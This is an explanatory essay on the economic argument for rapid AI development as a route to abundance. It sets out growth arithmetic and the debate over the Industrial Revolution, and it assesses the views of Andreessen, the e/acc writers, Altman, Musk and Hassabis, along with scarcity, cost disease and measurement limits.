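# The case for rapid AI development as a route to abundance

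## What the argument claims and the economic terms it needs

The case for rapid AI development as a route to abundance is the argument that artificial intelligence can make people much richer and healthier, so companies and governments should build it as fast as they can. Abundance here means a state in which the goods and services most people need take very little of their income or time. Accelerationists, who want to speed up technological progress, make the boldest version of the argument, and the investor Marc Andreessen is among the best known of them. Heads of AI companies, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, share much of this hope but do not always want to move as fast. Some critics are economists who expect the gains to be smaller or to go mainly to the owners of the machines. Others doubt that anyone can yet keep very capable AI under control.

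### The seven premises

Step by step, the argument comes to seven premises, the last of which doubles as its conclusion:

1. AI will do skilled work cheaply, including the work of programmers, engineers, doctors and scientists.
2. Cheap skilled work will raise productivity, and the economy will grow faster.
3. That growth will become material abundance and better health.
4. Most people will share in it.
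5. The AI systems will stay safe, doing what their developers and users intend.
6. Democratic government will hold, so that no company, faction or state uses AI to escape the control of voters.
7. Faster development is therefore better than slower development.

A person can accept the first six and still reject the seventh, because the first six describe an outcome and the seventh compares ways of reaching it. If the outcome is the same at any speed, faster is clearly better, because during each year of delay people die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure. But speed may affect whether the systems stay safe and whether democratic government holds. Someone who thinks that safety researchers and legislatures need time to do their work could expect a very good outcome if companies take fifteen years to build advanced AI, and a much worse one if they take three.

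Many economists take the prospect of large gains seriously without arguing for speed. In July 2026 more than 200 of them, including 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a short statement titled "We Must Act Now". As Lichtenberg reported in *'We are driving in the fog'* (2026), the signatories think AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. They consider both major gains in living standards and large-scale job losses possible. They call for research and for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer the technology. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a leading sceptic of claims about AI and productivity, also signed. The statement therefore shows agreement that the gains could be large enough to prepare for, but not agreement on how large they will be.

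Someone can also doubt a premise and keep the conclusion. A person who expects the new wealth to go mostly to the owners of data centres might still want AI quickly, along with higher taxes on those owners. Most of the premises have weaker and stronger versions. "The economy will grow faster" could mean an extra fraction of a percentage point a year or a doubling of income every few years, and the case for hurrying looks quite different in each.

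### The economic terms

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of everything an economy produces in a year. US GDP will be about $32 trillion in 2026, according to Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026). Economists adjust GDP for inflation when they measure growth, so a bakery that sells the same number of loaves at a higher price has not grown.

Because GDP counts things at their market price, it can be a poor guide to benefits that cost almost nothing. Adair Turner, a former chair of Britain's financial regulator, expects AI to provide many such benefits. In *AI will not supercharge GDP* (Turner, 2025), he cites the economist Martin Feldstein's point that smartphones had thousands of times the processing power of the biggest computers of the 1960s, yet the telecoms share of GDP hardly changed. Turner also describes the opposite problem, in which every firm uses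 AI to improve its advertising, their efforts cancel out, and consumers gain nothing. Abundance could therefore grow faster than GDP, and much AI use could add to neither.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. A bakery that makes 200 loaves in ten hours of work has a labour productivity of 20 loaves an hour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) that labour productivity in American businesses outside farming rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, close to the average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947.

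Capital means the lasting things people use to produce other things. The bakery's oven is capital, and so are a data centre's chips and buildings. A second oven may well let the bakery make more loaves per hour, even though nobody has learned to bake better.

Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. If the same bakers with the same ovens produce more bread because they have found a better schedule, TFP has risen. In 2025, output in the American private nonfarm business sector grew 2.6 percent, the combined inputs of capital and labour grew 1.7 percent, and TFP grew 0.8 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). The figures do not subtract exactly because of rounding. Because statisticians calculate TFP as a remainder, it includes economies of scale and the movement of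 resources between firms as well as new technology, so a rise in TFP does not prove that technology has improved. AI could raise output through capital, if companies add more computing equipment, or through TFP, if they use AI to find better ways of working.

The labour share is the fraction of income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital. If a bakery has $100 left after paying for flour and electricity, and $53 of that goes to the bakers, its labour share is 53 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the same figure for American nonfarm business in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947.

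Automation means handing a task from people to machines, as when the bakery buys a machine to knead the dough. If the machine lets the bakery make its 200 loaves with five hours of work instead of ten, labour productivity has doubled. If hourly pay, the price of bread and the number of loaves sold stay the same, the wage bill halves, and the bakers now receive $26.50 of every $100. The rest goes to whoever owns the machine. If competition pushes down the price of bread, customers get part of the gain, and if cheaper bread sells so well that the owner hires again, the bakers may recover some of their lost wages. Automation can therefore make the premise about productivity true without settling whether the premise about sharing is true.

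### What a growth rate means after fifteen years

Growth compounds, so an economy that grows at a rate *g* each year will have (1 + *g*)^*n* times its original income after *n* years. People are bad at calculating this in their heads, so the economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest deciding how much richer a country could plausibly be in 15 years, then working out the annual growth rate that implies. Doubling income in 15 years requires growth of 4.7 percent a year, while a tenfold increase requires 16.6 percent.

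| Growth per year | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 35 years |
| 3.3% | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 21 years |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times | 15 years |
| 10% | 4 times | 17 times | 7 years |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times | 4.5 years |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times | 2.6 years |

Rich countries are near the top of this table. The International Monetary Fund's July forecast, summarised in the Australian Industry Group's *Global forecasts July 2026* (2026), is for advanced economies to grow 1.7 percent in 2026 and 1.8 percent in 2027.

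The row for 3.3 percent is roughly what cautious economists mean by a large productivity gain from AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI would add up to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in its most optimistic scenario, and 0.2 to 0.4 points in its most conservative one. The top figure is large by recent standards, since labour productivity in the G7 countries grew only 0.6 percent a year from 2014 to 2023. An extra 1.3 percent on American GDP is worth $416 billion after one year, according to Conversable Economist. If a country's growth rose from 2 to 3.3 percent a year for 15 years, it would end up about a fifth richer than it would otherwise have been.

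Explosive growth means growth about ten times faster than in recent decades, roughly 20 to 30 percent a year or more. At those rates, income after 15 years would be between 15 and 51 times its present level. Tom Cunningham's compendium, *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), includes forecasts at both ends of the range: an extra 0.29 percent a year from a study at the European Central Bank, and an extra 30 percent from the research group Epoch AI. The larger number is about a hundred times the smaller. Both groups could truthfully say that they expect AI to raise growth, so that phrase is not very informative without a number.

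Moll and Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI's capabilities, yet they regard 4 to 5 percent annual growth as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and growth above 10 percent as extremely unlikely. They add that growth would speed up gradually, so the later years would have to make up for the slower early ones. An economy that grows 2 percent a year for the first five years would need to grow about 25 percent a year for the next ten to reach ten times its starting income.

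Tamay Besiroglu, who argues that explosive growth is possible in Asterisk's debate *The Great Inflection?*, points out that countries catching up with richer ones have already had double-digit growth. But those countries could copy machines and methods that existed elsewhere. A country at the technological frontier has nobody to copy, so it would need AI to supply new methods to grow that fast.

### The industrial revolution as precedent

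Besiroglu's broader point is that growth has sped up before, most recently with industrialisation. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* quotes the economist Steven Landsburg's account, in which almost everyone before industrialisation lived on the modern equivalent of $400 to $600 a year. Western incomes then began to rise by about three quarters of a percent a year. That rate was unprecedented, even though it takes about 93 years to double an income. Two centuries of compound growth, much of it at faster rates, produced the living standards of today's rich countries.

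Industrialization began in Britain, but workers there waited decades for their share of the gains. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose only 12 percent. He named the episode after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of the English working class in 1845. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose 90 percent and real wages rose 123 percent. In Allen's explanation, the new technology raised the demand for capital, and with it the rate of profit. The resulting inequality was part of how the economy grew, because owners saved and invested their profits. Once the stock of machinery had caught up with what the technology required, wages grew along with productivity.

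Crafts (2020), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, re-examined the episode with better data and found a much smaller gap. Between 1770 and 1820 output per worker rose about 16 percent and real earnings about 12 percent. The gap widened after 1820 but had mostly closed by 1850. Much of his disagreement with Allen is about which prices to use. Dividing wages by the cost of living shows how well workers lived, but calculating their share of income requires dividing by the prices of what they produced. The two sets of prices moved differently because British factories were making cotton cloth and other exports ever more cheaply. A mill hand's wage could buy only a little more food and rent, even as it came to equal the price of a good deal more cloth. Measured using the prices of what workers produced, labour's share rose from about 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in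 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44 percent. Profits did take a growing part of national income, but at the expense of landowners.

The wage figures remain in dispute. Crafts kept Allen's series for real earnings, but he notes two more recent ones. Between 1780 and 1840, real earnings rose 46.5 percent in Gregory Clark's series and 35 percent in the one by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf. Output per worker rose about 38 percent over the same years, so on those numbers there was hardly a pause. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them to Allen's, and Allen had already rejected Clark's earlier estimates as unconvincing.

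On the figures that Allen and Crafts use, a worker who started in 1770 would have seen very little improvement in a lifetime. Allen argues that the owners of capital took most of the gains. Crafts argues that the gains were small, because labour productivity grew less than 0.4 percent a year in the six decades after 1770 while the population was growing unusually fast. If Crafts is right, the industrial revolution is a weak guide to how the gains from an AI boom would be shared, because Britain in those decades did not have the rapid labour-saving progress that both optimists and pessimists expect from AI.

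## How accelerationist writers and laboratory leaders state the case

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) reads the same history much more simply. He claims that technology drives wages up and that 300 years of evidence prove it. Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that invests in technology startups. Most of his essay is short declarations that begin "We believe", and he offers evidence for few of them. But he also makes an argument about where growth comes from and who benefits from it.

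### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen writes that growth can come only from a larger population, more natural resources or better technology. He argues that populations in developed countries are shrinking and that the use of natural resources has physical and political limits, so only technology can keep growth going indefinitely. His list omits capital, although a country can grow for decades by adding machines and buildings. Most economists would still accept his conclusion about the long run, because each added machine raises output by less than the one before unless technology improves.

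Andreessen assumes that technology will keep improving at an increasing pace. He bases this on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", the idea that each technological advance makes the next ones come sooner, but he does not defend the law. He defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" to make sure the law keeps holding. In his account, AI would supply the ideas, and cheap energy, much of it nuclear, would let people carry them out. Eventually physical goods would become as cheap as pencils, which nobody minds lending and not getting back. He measures abundance by falling prices, since a lower price works like a pay rise for everyone who buys the product.

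In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Marc Andreessen argues that markets would spread the gains to most people. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its economic value, which leaves 98 percent for everybody else. This is the best evidence in the manifesto. But Nordhaus studied American business in the second half of the twentieth century, when rivals usually copied an invention sooner or later and competed away the inventor's profit. A few firms with enormous data centres might keep more. "Everybody else" also includes the owners of other businesses, so the estimate doesn't show what share of income goes to workers.

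Andreessen argues that technology raises workers' pay by making them more productive, because employers pay people according to what they add to output. He adds that comparative advantage guarantees high employment. According to this principle, from David Ricardo, even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from other people. Neither point guarantees workers a good living. A kneading machine can raise a bakery's output per hour without making an extra baker worth more to the owner. Comparative advantage implies that people will have something to sell, but it may sell for very little. Andreessen nevertheless rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals".

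Andreessen turns from argument to rhetoric when he discusses people who want restraint. He says a "demoralization campaign" against technology has lasted six decades, under names that include "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He also equates slowing AI with killing the people it would have saved. He declares that people will always be the masters of technology, which will not persuade anyone who doubts it, and he does not examine whether advanced AI could be dangerous.

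Andreessen says that his philosophy is not political and that he is not a utopian. Meyer (2023) disputed both claims the day after the manifesto was published, in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. The manifesto supports Meyer's view. In it, Andreessen lists statism, central planning and socialism among his enemies, wants as many prices as possible to be effectively zero, and thinks the world could easily hold 50 billion people. The blogger Nick Heer, in a post titled *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'*, agreed that progress is good but complained that the absolutist framing discourages disagreement and fact-checking.

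### Andreessen's later forecast

By November 2026 Andreessen was predicting much less. He was by then co-leading a task force that advises the US Federal Reserve on productivity and jobs. At a Fed conference in San Francisco on 16 November, he said AI's economic impact would disappoint both utopians and doomers, as Lichtenberg reported in *Both utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed* (2026).

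Andreessen divides the economy into fast and slow sectors. In the fast ones, such as consumer electronics and media, technology spreads quickly and prices fall. The slow ones are health care, education, housing, and law and government, where he says the law does not allow rapid change. A machine cannot get a medical degree, prescribe medication or join the bar. Rules also limit the building of houses and hospitals while the government subsidises buyers, so prices rise. As televisions and software get cheaper, their share of the economy shrinks and that of the slow sectors grows. Lichtenberg recognised this as a form of the economist William Baumol's "cost disease", though Andreessen blames the law, whereas Baumol blamed the nature of the work in services such as live music, where a string quartet still needs four players.

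Andreessen still opposes restraint. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), he and Horowitz called bad government policies the biggest threat to technology startups, and on 1 January 2026 their firm reposted its 2023 interview, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*. But in 2023 he wrote of an upward spiral that had been running for hundreds of years despite its opponents, whereas in San Francisco he thought the opponents might win and the economy "may just continue to stagnate". If he is right, even very capable AI will not bring abundance until legislators rewrite the rules for doctors, builders and lawyers.

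Other speakers at the conference described gains that are surprising given Andreessen's account. In *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*, Brown (2026) quotes Erik Wexler, head of the Providence hospital system, who said that AI tools for transcribing appointments save some physicians two to four hours of paperwork a day. Licensing evidently does not keep AI out of hospitals, since licensed doctors can use it, but the time saved may not reduce what patients pay.

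### Effective accelerationism and its appeal to physics

Andreessen ends the manifesto with a list of "patron saints". The first is @BasedBeffJezos, the account of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI chip company Extropic. Verdon announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, under the Beff Jezos name in May 2022, according to *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic history in The New Atlantis. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can and often worry about AI.

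Two months later Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, based the philosophy on thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Matter that receives a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more energy and disperses it. The physicist Jeremy England's name for this is dissipative adaptation.
2. Living things are good at capturing energy, and by reproducing they capture more. Evolution is a special case of the same process.
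3. Intelligence helps living things find resources. Companies and states are larger organisms that also compete for resources, and capitalism, which directs resources to the most useful of them, is itself a form of intelligence.
4. Physics therefore makes larger and smarter civilisations more likely, and people should help the process along by speeding up technology and markets.

The first three steps are claims about how things behave, and some are speculative. Even if all three are true, the "should" in the fourth does not follow from them. Beff Jezos and bayeslord supply the "should" by speaking of the "will of the universe". In a comment below the essay, a reader imagines a doctor who leaves a middle-aged woman's cancer untreated because the nutrients in her body will nourish younger living things. Her family would still want her treated, even if the doctor were right about the nutrients.

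A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc* calls this the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of concluding that something is good because it happens in nature. According to this critic, e/acc supporters reply that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. But if nobody can slow the process, it doesn't need a movement to speed it up. If regulators can slow it, resistance is not pointless, and supporters still have to explain why faster is better.

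E/acc also has a different goal from Andreessen, who wants more people and wants them to be rich. Beff Jezos and bayeslord have no particular allegiance to biological life, and Beff Jezos calls himself a post-humanist who expects intelligence to reach the stars in non-biological form. By that standard, a future in which machines flourished and people did not could be a success, though it would not be abundance in the sense of people being able to afford what they need.

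Their argument against regulation is stronger than the thermodynamic one and does not depend on it. Regulators see only part of a complicated economy and have to rely on simple models of it, so their rules often have unforeseen effects. Beff Jezos and bayeslord would rather let many firms experiment. They cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which in their version says that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. If every firm has to do the same thing, competition has nothing to select from. Andreessen makes a similar point by citing the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners lack the knowledge that buyers and sellers have.

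This is a good reason to prefer experiments to detailed rules when a failed experiment ruins only the firm that tried it. But a population cannot adapt after a failure that destroys all of it, and people who worry about advanced AI fear that kind of failure. Beff Jezos and bayeslord reply that natural selection will favour higher forms of intelligence, but this is unlikely to reassure someone who is afraid of losing to a higher intelligence.

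### Altman's two limits on progress

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), OpenAI head Sam Altman agrees with Andreessen that intelligence and energy matter most. He calls them the fundamental limits on human progress and expects both to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With enough of both "(and good governance)," he writes, "we can theoretically have anything else."

Altman expects AI progress to speed up further progress in several ways. AI already helps researchers build better AI, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". In full recursive self-improvement, AI would do the research that produces its successors. Revenue from AI also pays for more data centres. People would have to make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, but those robots could then mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and data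 centres.

Altman argues that once machines build the data centres, the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of electricity. He says that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys the electricity for almost 20,000 queries. For now, AI companies also have to pay for chips, buildings and research, and an AI agent that works for hours uses far more electricity than one short reply. Cheap intelligence would mainly lower the price of things like software and legal advice, where people pay for someone's thinking. Altman's argument relies on robots to make houses cheap as well.

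Altman does not define "good governance", but he suggests an order of work. First, solve alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people really want over the long term. Then make superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, cheap and widely available without letting any person, company or country control too much of it. Society would set broad limits on how people use it. He admits that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but he expects the world to get rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before.

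Altman, unlike Andreessen, makes abundance conditional. But he begins his essay by saying that "the takeoff has started", and he includes no plan for what to do if AI becomes superintelligent before anyone has solved alignment.

### Musk and Hassabis in 2026

In an interview released on 26 September 2026, Elon Musk predicted a billion humanoid robots no later than the next decade, as Fore reported in *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future* (2026). Getting from Altman's first million to a billion takes about ten doublings, or ten years if the number of robots doubles every year. Musk thinks the robots could make more than people could consume. Everyone would then have a "universal high income", and money might stop mattering. Fore points out that Musk has made similar predictions for years and has repeatedly postponed the date.

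At the White House three days later, Musk called an "age of abundance" the most likely outcome. He said that everyone in the world could have better medical care than anyone present had (Hilotin, 2026, *Elon Musk*). He also said that jobs would change as they always have, citing the human "computers" who once filled buildings doing calculations by hand. This is hard to reconcile with what he had said in the interview, because the human computers could move to work that machines were unable to do, while Musk expects robots to take on even childcare and teaching.

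Musk did not explain in either set of remarks who would own the robots, or how people who owned none would get their high income. Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work, addresses that question in its essay "Life after work". At the end of October, *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction* (Pavithran, 2026) reported Musk's view that saving money is also pointless. People who stop saving because of that view could run short of money if he has the date wrong again.

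Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, is just as hopeful about the size of the gains. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he predicted that AGI's effect would be "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed", and that resources might no longer limit human progress.

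Hassabis's claim is hard to turn into a growth rate. On Allen's figures, British output per worker rose 46 percent in the 60 years after 1780. The same rise in six years would mean growth of 6.5 percent a year. Ten successive rises of that size in six years would mean 88 percent a year, though Hassabis may have meant neither rate.

Hassabis is confident that people can deal with the technical risks, but only if they take the time, and he says a commercial and geopolitical race is preventing this. He proposes an American standards body funded mostly by the industry. AI companies would at first volunteer their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before a company could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.

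Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis hoped to have the watchdog running before the end of the year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote "Machines of Loving Grace", a well-known essay on the benefits of AI, wants a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models.

Hassabis writes that even if the technical work succeeds, people will need new economic models for a "post-scarcity world". His company's DeepMind Institute has published an essay evaluating eleven possible policies.

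By October he expected AGI in two to three years, down from his estimate of three to five earlier in 2026. The Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻, 2026), in *From "three to five years" to "two to three years"*, also reports his view that bad regulation is worse than none, and that legislators who rush to regulate a technology before people understand it will almost certainly get it wrong. This is consistent with starting from voluntary tests, but if AGI is only two or three years away, little time is left to make them compulsory.

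### Where they disagree

None of these texts and speeches includes a forecast of GDP growth, so the table gives the nearest thing that each author offers.

| Author | How much growth | How soon | Role of government | What must go right first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, 2023 | No upper limit; goods as cheap as pencils | No date | Leave markets alone | People reject calls for restraint |
| Andreessen, November 2026 | Possibly very little | No date | Its rules hold back much of the economy | Lawmakers free the slow sectors |
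| Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022 | A civilisation that spreads beyond the solar system | No date | As little central control as possible | Firms stay free to experiment |
| Altman, 2025 | In theory, enough for anything | The 2030s | "Good governance" and broad limits on use | Alignment, then wide access |
| Musk, September 2026 | More than people can consume | A billion robots no later than the next decade | Not stated | AI improves and robots become cheap |
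| Hassabis, 2026 | Ten times the industrial revolution | AGI in two to three years | Tests before release, and a slowdown if necessary | Developers control the technical risks |

Andreessen and the e/acc writers think the main danger is that people will hold the technology back, while Altman, Hassabis and Amodei think AI itself could do great harm if its developers get it wrong. Musk's September remarks were closer to the accelerationists' view, but other leaders at the White House event talked about risks and safety measures (Kanchwala, *Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance*, 2026).

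However, stating a condition does not slow anyone down. Hassabis calls the race a problem while running one of the companies in it. Unlike Altman's essay, his proposal would give an outside body some power to enforce the condition.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics often point out that these authors make money from the technology they praise. Molly White's *Effective obfuscation*, published in Citation Needed, describes both e/acc and effective altruism as a "thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's usual impulses. Mike Masnick argued on the blog Techdirt in June 2026 that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz had wanted access and power all along. He also noted that Andreessen, who says he speaks for small startups, has sat on Meta's board for years.

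The sums at stake are large. Andreessen Horowitz raised more than $15 billion in new funds in January 2026. Andreessen also helps lead a Fed task force, and Lichtenberg found no ethics or recusal terms on its web page, though the group only advises and Andreessen has no vote on interest rates. Musk's $1 trillion pay package at Tesla includes a goal of delivering a million humanoid robots. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that raised $2.1 billion in May.

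An advocate's financial interest in AI does not make the argument wrong. Anyone can check how Nordhaus made his estimate, whoever cites it. Some advocates may also have invested in AI because they already expected it to transform the world. Financial interest matters more when readers have to take a forecast on trust, as with Musk's forecast of a billion robots.

Some of these statements also seem to go against the speaker's interest. Andreessen, who invests in AI, told the central bank that AI would disappoint, and Hassabis, who runs an AI laboratory, asked for an authority that could slow his own company down. A determined critic could still find selfish motives for both. Andreessen's forecast supports the deregulation he wants for startups, and a company as large as Google can afford safety tests more easily than a new rival can, although Hassabis would exempt models that are not at the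 frontier. Critics can find a selfish motive for almost any position on AI, so motives are not much help in deciding which position is right.

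## What abundance means and what would stay scarce

Andreessen, Altman and Musk all promise abundance, but they mean different things by it. Andreessen measures it by falling prices. Altman, in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, defines wealth as buying power, so people can get richer through lower prices or more money. According to Fortune (2026), Musk expects everyone to have a "you can have whatever you want" income, with no limit on goods, services or education.

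Abundance can mean very low prices for particular goods, a high average income, or the end of scarcity. A country can have one without the others. In the United States, as Altman's essay notes, televisions have become cheaper while housing has become much more expensive. Average income can be high in a country where many people are poor. If abundance means that necessities take little of most people's income or time, it requires more than cheap televisions but much less than the end of scarcity.

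### Five things people want

| | Could AI make it very cheap? | What if everyone's income doubled? | Could everyone have all they want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medical diagnosis | Yes, apart from scans and blood tests | More people could pay for one | Nearly |
| A house in a central district | The building, perhaps; the site, no | Buyers would bid up the site | No |
| A place at a famous university | The teaching, yes; the place, no | Competition for places would continue | No |
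| A live concert | Recordings, yes; the performer's evening, no | Fans would bid up the best seats | No |
| An hour of a friend's attention | It has no price | Friends might work less and have more time | No |

Medical diagnosis is the optimists' best example of abundance. Once an AI system can diagnose reliably, each additional diagnosis costs little and doesn't leave fewer for other patients, though treatment may still be expensive.

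Housing is harder to make abundant. In his 2021 essay, Altman imagines robots building a house "on land you already own", which leaves out the cost of land, the most expensive part of a house in central London or San Francisco. He was more cautious in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, where he said that housing "looks super hard" and that status goods would get more expensive. He expected food to be cheaper within a decade, and he bet that people would spend less on health care. Cowen thought they would spend more, because they would live longer and have more treatments to buy.

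A place at a famous university is a positional good, meaning that its value depends partly on other people not having it. AI tutors could give everyone excellent teaching, but if the university admitted everyone, a place there would no longer set anyone apart. Penthouses would also stay scarce because a tower has only one top floor, though Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income"* jokes that everyone will live in one in Musk's future.

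People seem to value exclusion even when they can't show off. Imas's *What will be scarce?* describes experiments in which anonymous participants offered roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some randomly chosen people would be unable to get it.

Concerts and friendship are relational goods, which people value partly because of who provides them. In another experiment that Imas describes, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised a print's value by 44 percent if a human had made it, but by only 21 percent if AI had. Altman made a similar prediction about poetry, telling Cowen that AI will eventually write a perfect poem and that Cowen won't care. He compared this to chess, where players still care about beating the person opposite them even though computers play better.

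Land, energy and minerals are scarce because making things uses them. AI can help engineers find copper or waste less of it, but robots still need some. Ruan (2026) suggests in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that human attention and trusted institutions may also stay scarce. Attention could become harder to get, because companies with the same AI tools can all produce good offers, but customers have time to look at only a few.

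### Baumol's cost disease

Some services get more expensive because other industries improve. *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury*, from Andreessen's firm a16z, illustrates this with Agatha Christie's remark that she had never expected to be rich enough to own a car or too poor to have servants. A middle-class American household can now lease a new car every two years but has to share a nanny with the neighbours.

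Suppose an economy produces only apps and piano lessons, and labour is the only cost.

1. A programmer makes one app a day and a piano teacher gives five lessons. Both earn $200 a day, so an app costs $200 and a lesson costs $40.
2. AI lets the programmer make ten apps a day. Competition lowers the price of apps and raises programmers' pay. If pay doubles to $400, an app costs $40.
3. Piano teachers could become programmers, so music schools have to pay them $400 as well.
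4. A teacher still gives only five lessons a day, so a lesson now costs $80.

The price of a lesson has doubled, although the lesson is the same. People can still afford it because their pay has doubled too. A day's pay still buys five lessons, or ten apps, up from one.

If the economy has 100 workers, and people want five lessons for every app whatever the prices, the workers end up as follows:

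| Apps per programmer per day | Programmers | Piano teachers | Apps per day | Lessons per day | Share of spending on lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 250 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 91 | 91 | 455 | 91% |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 99 | 495 | 99% |

The first tenfold improvement in making apps raises consumption by 82 percent, but the second adds only about 9 percent, because by then nearly everyone is teaching the piano and that work has not become any faster. Economists who model AI and growth call this kind of limit a bottleneck. It would be weaker if people bought many more apps as the price fell.

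*Another cost disease*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that rising prices in sectors with slow productivity growth are mostly harmless when everyone's pay rises too. They do harm when those sectors supply something essential, such as health care, because cheap bread does little for a person who can't afford a doctor. People whose pay has not risen are also worse off.

Robots would cure Baumol's cost disease if they could do the work of sectors with slow productivity growth well and cheaply enough, and if the law and customers accepted them. A music school with robot teachers would not have to match programmers' pay. The land under a house in a city center would stay expensive, because its price comes from the shortage of land, not wages.

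Some customers will want a human teacher, however good the robots are. Imas expects spending to move towards such services as people get richer. He cites Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas. Philip Trammell, an economist who studies AI and growth, objected in a comment below the essay. He argued that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet people today, who are hundreds of times richer than people were then, spend almost none of their income on them. This is presumably because inventors have given people so many other things to buy, and it could happen again if AI speeds up invention. Imas's essay had already noted that care, education and hospitality also count as such services, and that together they employ nearly 50 million Americans.

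### Why GDP can miss the gains

When statisticians calculate growth, they weight each product by its share of spending. In the last row of the table, apps are 1 percent of spending, so doubling the number of apps would add only about 1 percent to measured output. But a price reflects what one more app is worth to a buyer, so it doesn't capture how much worse life would be with no apps. Coey (2025), using a similar example with houses and computer code, argues that measured growth could stagnate while people became much richer in every way that matters.

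GDP can miss the benefits of free goods. If a parent gets reliable medical advice from a free chatbot instead of paying $100 to see a doctor, the family is better off, but GDP may fall by $100. New goods are also hard to measure. When the first cure for a disease appears, statisticians have no earlier price to compare it with.

GDP can also rise without making people better off, such as when they spend more on things they later regret. An essay from the Niskanen Center cites the recent American boom in sports gambling as an example of abundance that seems to have done harm. AI could add to the problem if companies use it to create the wants they then satisfy.

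The economist Diane Coyle thinks most research on AI and growth leaves out the basic question of what the extra productivity is for. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, Coyle (2026) observes that an hour of good reading light took three hours of work to pay for in the mid-nineteenth century and less than half a second by the late twentieth. Electricity generation is now only about 2 percent of British GDP, and printing is 0.5 percent. Both technologies are indispensable, but neither drives growth now. If AI succeeds, she expects its share of the economy to shrink in the same way. Further growth would then depend on problems that people still want solved, and she predicts that more of the value will come from human relationships and trust.

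Among the optimists, Andreessen believes that human wants are infinite, and Altman expects people to find "new things to want". Wants have kept growing so far. But people can want things they do not need, and the new wants may be for positional goods, which extra output cannot supply to everyone.

### Do innovators keep only 2 percent?

Andreessen's claim that inventors leave 98 percent of the value to everyone else comes from Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). Nordhaus compared profit margins with productivity growth in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. If innovators had kept most of the gains, margins should have been much higher when productivity was growing fast, but they were only slightly higher. He estimated that innovators keep about 7 percent of the gain in the first year. He assumed, based on patent renewal data, that this share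 then shrinks by about 20 percent a year as rivals catch up. On these figures, innovators keep 2.2 percent of an innovation's total value over its life, with a range of 1.3 to 3.3 percent.

Nordhaus's 2.2 percent includes only profits above a normal return on investment. If a company spends $100 billion on data centres and a normal return is 10 percent, the figure excludes the first $10 billion of its annual profit. AI needs a lot of capital, so its owners could receive much more than 2.2 percent of the value even if his estimate is right.

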